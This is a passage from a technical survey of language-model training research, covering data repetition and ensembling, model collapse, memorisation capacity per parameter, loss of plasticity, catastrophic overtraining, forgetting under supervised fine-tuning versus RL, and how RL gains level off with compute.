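Findings differ on how the value of repeated tokens changes with the amount of training. Chai and Xiong found that repeats keep their value longer when a model sees more tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after about five epochs, and at 300, after about ten. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which studied both repetition and paraphrasing, also found that the value of such tokens saturates, but its fitted law implies the opposite trend. Chai and Xiong suspect that the fitting method caused the discrepancy, because where the loss curve is nearly flat,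 a tiny error in a fitted law becomes a large error in the estimated value of a token. Their own values come from measured curves, which avoids that problem, though their largest model in this comparison had only 361 million parameters.

### How much of the data limit belongs to the recipe

For half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, any further computation makes the model worse. This may not be a hard ceiling, because they trained without weight decay and other experiments show that the turning point shifts substantially when the training method changes.

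Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. With standard settings, both more epochs and more parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs separately for each model size, and the largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, and a fitted curve approached 3.43.

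A second change, ensembling, lowered the asymptote again. An ensemble is a group of models, trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. Overfitting makes the models err in different ways, so averaging cancels part of the error. Training several models of 300 million parameters worked better than training one very large model.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
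|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, model size without limit | 3.43 |
| Tuned ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, members without limit | 3.27 |
| Ensemble with both size and members without limit | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. They base this estimate on curves fitted to the asymptotes of other curves, each with only a handful of points. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Most of the benefit can be kept without running a large system. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

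In a repeat of the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the recipes differed in how much text they needed, but all of them approached a similar floor, between 1.89 and 1.96, as the text grew. A better recipe seems to act like a larger supply of text. The floor hardly changed between recipes, as one would expect if it reflects the unpredictability of the text.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, turned these findings into rules for allocating a given amount of compute. They noticed that with Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the best achievable loss on small collections of text rises once compute exceeds a modest amount. On 100 million tokens, their version of that recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 arithmetic operations. Adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the model's size and number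 of epochs delayed the rise but didn't remove it. Adding ensembles did remove it, at least up to 10^20 operations, where the loss was below 3.20. In their formula, though, the gain from ensembling also levels off, because it is proportional to roughly 1 − 1/M for M members. Two members bring about half of the possible gain, and ten bring about 90%.

Other remedies make smaller differences. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hiding random parts of the input during training had about the same effect as using 1.3 times as much unique text. All these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and it is not yet known whether larger models would gain as much.

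Fine-tuning can benefit from much more repetition than pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B was fine-tuned on long worked solutions. For the same number of updates, many passes through 200 examples improved its reasoning scores more than one pass through a larger set, and led it to forget less of its general knowledge. This is consistent with the pretraining results because the model already knew a great deal before fine-tuning, and the test measured accuracy on reasoning problems instead of loss on unseen text.

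### Whether an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Even with a floor on loss, a model that only imitates text written by people can do better than people at some skills.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of chess games. The model could sometimes play better than every player in its data. The paper proves that sampling at a low temperature can produce this result, and tests the explanation in experiments. Sampling at temperature T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses moves in the proportions it has learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always chooses the most probable move.

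Suppose that in some type of position, every player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of four inferior moves 15% of the time. A perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the imitator finds the best move 93% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which is the best one here because the players' errors are spread across four alternatives.

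Low temperature helps when people make different mistakes, but it hurts when they share a misconception. If 60% of the players fall for one tempting mistake and 40% find the best move, then by the same arithmetic a temperature of 0.25 lowers the share of best moves to about 16%, and the imitator plays worse than the people it learned from. At most, lowering the temperature produces a player who always makes the most popular choice.

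Predicting a text can also require more ability than writing it. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product before the factors, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise it, which is much harder. Similarly, a report of an experiment contains a result that its writer did not know beforehand. The training objective therefore rewards some abilities that no writer had. A network may not acquire them, however, since such examples may be rare and the patterns behind them hard to find.

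### Training on a model's own output

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write more. Shumailov and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on model-written text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), which summarizes this line of research, performance slowly degrades over the generations when each model learns from its predecessor's output, and rare content disappears first. This is usually called model collapse.

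Rare content disappears because every generation learns from a finite sample, and larger samples slow this process without stopping it. If a word is expected to occur once in the generated text, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur at all. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives the word a probability of zero, so it can't reappear later. For a word expected ten times, the chance of losing it in one generation is about one in 22,000, but its frequency drifts and may eventually reach zero. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. They also showed that the spread of a bell-shaped distribution shrinks to zero after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation.

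These results assume that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested adding the generated text to the original text instead, and found that collapse no longer occurs. A rare word in the human text then stays in every later training set, even when the generated samples omit it. Developers can usually keep their human text, so they can avoid collapse in practice, but they can't always tell which new text from the web was written by people.

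A model trained partly on another model's output can outperform the model that generated it. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the mixture. The new model clearly outperformed the first, and its loss matched the 3.43 they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that the new model in effect combines what the first model learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much as an ensemble does. Some theoretical accounts still make degradation sound unavoidable. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output is forgetting by definition, and describes its own explanation as tautological. This definition also covers changes that make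 predictions better.

The generated text contained no new facts, so this gain must have come from better use of the original tokens. Generated text can carry new information if something outside the model checks it. Running a program shows whether it works. Playing a game to the end shows who won, so self-play can produce useful training data without human examples.

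## What a network of fixed size can hold and keep learning

However good the data, a network has a fixed number of parameters in which to store what it learns. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and no series of updates can make it hold more. This limit comes from the architecture, meaning the network's size and layout. Other limits come from the training method, when the network could hold or do more but the updates don't achieve this. A flat learning curve looks the same in both cases, so it takes experiments to distinguish them.

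### How much one parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage using biographies of invented people. They generated up to 20 million, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. A program drew these details at random, so the information they contain can be calculated. The birth date takes about 16 bits and each of the next four items takes 7 or 8. The place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The total is roughly 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

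Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on the biographies and used how well each model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This came to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width. At that rate, one person's details take up about 23 parameters, and a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. They estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

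To store 2 bits per parameter, a model had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. After 100 exposures, it had stored only 1 bit per parameter. Every architecture tested came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, which suggests that longer training would add little. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

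The training text affects how much of this capacity goes to useful facts. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. When a marker similar to a website's name was put before each useful passage, models of the same size stored half as much as without the junk.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Because the strings contained no facts or patterns, a model could predict them only by memorising them. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, recording that token with the model's help takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the model must have stored the other 10. Adding up these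 savings over the whole dataset gives the total the model has memorised.

As the dataset grew, this total rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. Across models, the average was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

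The figures of 2 and 3.6 differ partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues credit a model for any information it retains about an exact string. The biography experiments test for facts that a model has seen in many wordings and can use to answer questions. Repetition may also matter. Over a million updates of 2,048 strings each, a model trained on 36,000 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. One model memorised about 3.6 million bits from most datasets but only 2 million from the largest, which had eight million strings, each seen about 256 times.

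Both figures are also lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data test to random labels and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as plausible and estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up, but capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all three experiments.

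### When the network is full

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the random-string test had about 20 million parameters.

Meta trained its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at 7 terabytes, which looks too low. If the text were compressed using a model with a loss like the 1.94 predicted for Chinchilla, each token would still take about 2.8 bits, and the whole text would fill about 5 terabytes. Llama 3 can store only one bit per 520 tokens, so it cannot memorize the whole corpus.

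Morris and colleagues trained models on web text datasets of different sizes. The models memorised small datasets almost completely. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded it, while memory of individual passages declined. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, models trained on very little text could always complete it. Models trained on a lot of text completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Every passage in these datasets was unique, so the results do not rule out a model memorising text that recurs often in an ordinary corpus.

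One explanation is that a full network can reduce its loss further only by storing something that helps with many examples at once. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and memorising each answer separately would take about 8.5 million bits, the capacity of 2.4 million parameters. The rule for adding column by column takes far less space and also works for longer numbers. Limited storage therefore puts a hard cap on how many arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a network can hold. It is much less restrictive for skills that a short rule can capture, and may even push the network towards finding the rule.

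### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through all of them once. Training changes what the layers compute but not how many there are. A model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of processing before it produces the next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a hard geometry problem. It can do a lot in each round because it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. But a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later round.

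Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. Following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no network with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length while staying a reasonable size.

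Writing out the reasoning relaxes this limit. When a model writes down the order of the cups after the first swap, those words become part of its input, and the next pass can start from the recorded result. If it writes ten tokens for each swap, the 1,000 swaps get 10,000 passes and up to 320,000 rounds of processing. The model is then limited by the length of answer allowed and the reliability of each step, since one wrong line can make everything after it wrong. With the same parameters, a model may fail at a task when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write at length.

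### Networks that stop learning

A network with spare capacity can still lose some of its plasticity, which is its ability to keep learning new things after long training.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of small tasks. Each task used two of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The possible pairs give about half a million tasks of similar difficulty. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. It got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and at some learning rates below it.

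The same thing can happen when the task never changes. In another experiment, a simulated ant was trained to walk with PPO, the RL algorithm mentioned earlier. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps but collapsed with further training, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. RL may be especially prone to this because the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

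Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the declining networks had gone dead. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the output is always zero, and so is the gradient on the unit's weights, so ordinary updates cannot make it active again. The units also became more alike, as shown by a sharp fall in the stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that account for 99% of the activity in a layer. In the ant's network, the weights also kept growing, so an update of a given size changed them by a smaller proportion.

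Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units throughout training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent inputs. The lowest-scoring units get new random incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are set to zero so that the reset does not disturb what the network already computes. New units are not reset until they have had time to become useful. In one network, the method reset only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

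With this change, the image classifiers kept their plasticity throughout the experiments, and the ant kept improving over 50 million steps. Penalising large weights also helped, though it kept the weights in the ant's network so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. Since the same networks could keep learning under a different update rule, the loss of plasticity came from the training method and not from their size.

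### Does this happen to language models?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test on text. They used transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

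More training on the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn at first, but later made it harder. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model began to get worse after the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. Three of the smaller models also declined when they were trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

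The onset followed a rough power law:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to lose plasticity. Extended to one billion parameters, the law gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and extended to seven billion, about 9 trillion. On this estimate, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be past the turning point. That is a long way beyond the tested sizes, however, and two of the eight models fitted the law poorly.

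The decline was also small and hard to interpret. The measure combines how well a model predicts Vietnamese at the start with how fast it improves, so part of the decline could reflect a worse starting point. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found dead or nearly dead units, growing weights, and attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) that drew on almost all tokens or almost none. None of these matched the decline in every model. In the model with 106 million parameters, for example, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. The researchers did not test resetting units, but other work suggests that the training method matters here too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay in pretraining makes a model gain more from later fine-tuning, even in some cases where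 it makes the base model worse.

### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned on the same instruction data, the longer-trained copy scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

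The drop appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for a model of this size (20 tokens per parameter). A seven-billion-parameter OLMo showed no drop up to 3 trillion tokens. When the researchers instead taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, but some of the model's older abilities got worse.

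They looked for the cause by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and then adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster than it became fragile, so its performance after the noise also improved. Later, the growing fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower rate postponed the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

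Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the way trainers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Their explanation rests on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights move. In a valley with sharpness λ, the slope at a distance d from the bottom is λd. An update with learning rate η therefore changes the distance to

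(1 − ηλ) × d.

If the sharpness λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each update overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than it started, so the weights leave the valley. A learning rate of 0.001 rules out valleys with a sharpness above 2,000. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 raises that limit to 20,000, where the same small change to the weights raises the loss ten times as much as at 2,000. Language models use a more complicated update rule, so this calculation is only a rough guide for them, though other experiments also find that their sharpness rises when the learning rate falls.

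Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, at a range of learning rates. Among copies that reached the same loss on the new data, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Limited capacity cannot explain that difference, because the copies were the same size and fitted the new data equally well.

The learning rate at the end of pretraining may not fully explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile. In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, the rate fell to zero in every run, yet the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Longer runs also spend more updates at low rates, so this result does not refute the learning-rate explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports that explanation with direct interventions. In models with 60 million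 parameters, a method that steers training away from sharp valleys delayed the onset of overtraining. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final period in which it falls also reduced forgetting, even where these changes made the base model slightly worse.

Researchers disagree about whether overtraining is a loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat the two as the same phenomenon. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, since they change too easily and lose old skills in the process. The OLMo results contain some evidence for each view. The instruction-tuned model did worse on the skill it was being taught, while the model trained on images learned its new skill and mainly lost old ones.

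### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during later training. It can cancel the gains from further training, because the model gets worse at other tasks as it improves on one. How much a model forgets depends heavily on whose answers it learns from.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL. The researchers trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested general abilities that the training had not covered. When models scored the same on the new task, those trained with RL had kept their old abilities almost intact, while the supervised ones had lost a good deal.

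The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence is averaged over the base model's answers, so it is large mainly when the trained model no longer gives answers that the base model gave. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how it was measured. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

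The image experiment shows why two equally accurate models can forget different amounts. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and if it was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for an even digit, the base model answers "4" half the time, "8" 30% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. RL rewards "4" and "8" equally, so the trained model might answer "4" 62% of the time, "8" 37% and an odd digit 1%. Supervised training on examples always labelled "8" might lead to 98% for "8", 1% for "4" and 1% for odd digits. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the base model is 0.43 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

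Supervised training, like RL, can keep the changes to a network small. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the base model's own answers, it forgot even less than it did under RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. The table gives percentage-point changes in accuracy for the largest Llama model after training on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or solving arithmetic puzzles.

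| Trained on | Method | That task | Other tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Supervised | +25.2 | −27.8 |
| Instructions | RL | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| MMLU | Supervised | +11.1 | −38.5 |
| MMLU | RL | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Supervised | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | RL | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute RL's milder forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers produced by the current model. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL algorithm that does not compare attempts with a group average also forgot little. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, because the model being trained soon differed from the original. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting and took less computation than full RL.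 In a simplified simulation, however, RL also forgot when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

They found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In one case, RL produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss of old skills, while supervised training of another model on another task produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. The measure may therefore work better for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a large shift on the new task should damage unrelated skills.

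Lack of space probably doesn't explain the forgetting. The MMLU training set had 12,000 examples. Even if the model stored 1,000 bits about each, they would take up about 0.04% of the capacity estimated above for eight billion parameters, yet the model lost 38.5 points on other tasks after supervised training on them. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that a little retraining can restore forgotten abilities, which suggests that fine-tuning often leaves a skill in the network and only stops the model from using it.

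## How reinforcement learning gains level off with compute

A model can stop improving under reinforcement learning even when it has room for new skills. Its success rate on a fixed set of problems usually rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Researchers fit formulas to this curve to estimate the level at which it will flatten, and compare the estimates to learn what determines that level.

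### A curve with an asymptote

Khatri and colleagues use the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computation spent on RL and R(C) is the success rate on problems kept out of training. They measure C in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for an hour. R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the most that training can add. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

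If the asymptote is 0.61, R₀ is 0.30, B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 0.455 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.548 after 16,000 and 0.592 after 64,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 0.093 and the second adds 0.044. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.592 after 16,000 GPU-hours, but the asymptote would still be 0.61, because B and C_mid affect only how quickly the success rate approaches it.

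Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, most of them with the eight-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems described earlier. They set aside 1,000 problems at random and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. The average success rate each time gave one point on the curve. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because the success rate rose almost in a straight line then.

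Their largest run with this model lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half and got an asymptote of 0.645, and the second half followed the prediction closely. This forecast was easier than it sounds, because by 50,000 GPU-hours the fitted curve had already covered about 93% of the distance to its asymptote, and doubling the computation would take it to 98%. If the success rate started at 0.30, the second half would add less than two percentage points. The run is good evidence that the curve had flattened, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the asymptote much earlier.

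### Which choices move the asymptote

The table gives the fitted values for several of the larger runs. Three repeats of the standard run suggest an error margin of about 0.02 for the asymptote.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, eight billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Batch size of 512 instead of 768 | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
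| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

The larger model raised the asymptote most. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, but they slowed early progress. If the standard run and the run with longer answers both start at 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.52 for the standard run and 0.34 for the other after 4,000 GPU-hours. The run with longer answers takes the lead only after about 35,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two after a few thousand GPU-hours would choose the recipe with the lower asymptote.

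In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the type of loss also affected the asymptote, which was much higher for two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, than for *DAPO*'s. *DAPO*'s loss uses clipping, which removes a token in a successful attempt from the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds a limit. CISPO caps the weight of such a token but keeps it in the update. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

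Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers, both in the program that generates the attempts and in the one that computes the updates, raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. This error enters the ratio of new to old probability and distorts the update. The higher precision removes much of the mismatch.

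Other choices mainly changed the speed. These included how the loss averages over tokens and answers, how the algorithm rescales advantages, and a penalty on long answers. With the total batch fixed, changing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 8, 24 or 32 also made little difference, with asymptotes between 0.585 and 0.595. The paper's abstract says that how training problems are selected and how generation is coordinated with updates also mainly affect speed, but later passages say that both raised the asymptote.

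A later experiment makes it harder to attribute the asymptote to any single ingredient. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted asymptotes differed by no more than the margin of error. Even reverting to lower precision or to *DAPO*'s loss hardly changed the asymptote, although *DAPO*'s loss slowed training. Khatri and colleagues suggest that higher precision helps most with losses like those of GRPO and *DAPO*, where it prevents numerical instability. The 0.52 asymptote therefore reflected a particular combination of loss and precision. The early comparisons also used runs of only about 3,500 to 7,000 GPU-hours, because several weaker recipes became unstable after that.

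An unstable run does not approach an asymptote. The usual warning sign was a rise in truncated answers, meaning those cut off at the length limit. When 10 to 15% of answers were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. A GRPO recipe failed this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In the combined recipe, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the run.

The choice of test can also determine whether a run appears to have stopped improving. With small batches, scores on separate mathematics benchmarks stagnated early while the success rate on the 1,000 held-out problems was still rising. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the model was still improving on familiar kinds of problem after it had stopped improving on others.

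The asymptote therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Khatri and colleagues raised it several times without changing the network's size or starting parameters.

### How pretraining sets the level that RL reaches

Every run in that comparison started from a fully pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the pretraining. They used chess, where a small model can play reasonably well and a program can check every move exactly, so it was practical to repeat the whole sequence of training stages many times.

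The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and were pretrained to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens, with four tokens per move. A supervised stage then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. The final stage was RL on chess puzzles, with eight attempts at the same puzzle in each group. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

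RL takes a lot of compute even at this scale, so Shen and colleagues based their main analysis on 36 RL runs, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Pretraining loss predicted puzzle accuracy after RL very well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 after a small amount of RL and −0.99 after a large amount. A value of −1 would mean that the model with the lower loss always did better. Pretraining loss was a weaker predictor of accuracy just before RL, which suggests that some of what pretraining contributes becomes visible only after RL.

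Their formula for accuracy after RL has two parts:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20),

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations spent on RL. The first part, f(L), is the accuracy after 10^20 operations of RL. The second, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation. That gain was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, for models with more parameters.

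In this formula, a small change in pretraining loss makes a large difference to predicted accuracy. On the harder puzzles used for the fit, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the predicted accuracy after 10^20 operations from about 24% to 30%. Pretraining loss has a floor, which Shen and colleagues estimate at 0.412 for their chess games. Putting that value into the formula gives about 68%, so unlimited pretraining followed by a fixed amount of RL would still leave many puzzles unsolved. The 68% figure is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the estimated floor.

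The formula did well on runs left out of the fit, with a typical error of about 0.02 when it also predicted the pretraining loss. The error more than doubled, to 0.048, when all the runs of the largest model were left out. Tests on two further model sizes, 32 million and 410 million parameters, gave a typical error of 0.023.

Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model lasted long enough for accuracy to approach a plateau. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve with an asymptote to each of these ten runs, much as Khatri and colleagues had done. The asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear fit to pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. All ten runs used the same model size and RL method, so longer pretraining alone roughly quadrupled the accuracy that RL could reach. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the asymptotes of the larger models would take about ten times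 as much RL compute per run.

Within a fixed compute budget, longer pretraining leaves less compute for RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. At small budgets, switching to RL early meant starting it with a model that played poorly, and the additional RL did not make up for that.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters, largely on mathematical text, and applied the same further training to 14 copies saved at different points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Copies with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and copies that had seen more tokens improved faster. This supports the general relationship but not the particular numbers found for chess, which has a tiny vocabulary and requires no knowledge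 of the world.

### What RL changes, move by move

Researchers can also use chess to see which choices RL strengthens. Before RL and at several points during it, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 lines of reasoning per puzzle from one model with 50 million parameters and estimated the probability of every legal move.

After 750 updates, RL had made the model more decisive on average, but it had also changed which moves the model preferred. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model more decisive everywhere, but even the best-fitting temperature, about 0.74, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. The best temperature also varied widely from puzzle to puzzle.

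On easy puzzles, the most common change was that a correct move already among the model's top three became more likely. On harder puzzles, two other changes became more common. In one, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In the other, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's top-ranked wrong move became more likely.

Both changes appeared in one puzzle from the hardest group. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. The supervised stage spread the probability over many moves, but the right one was still unlikely. Over 750 RL updates, the right move became the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

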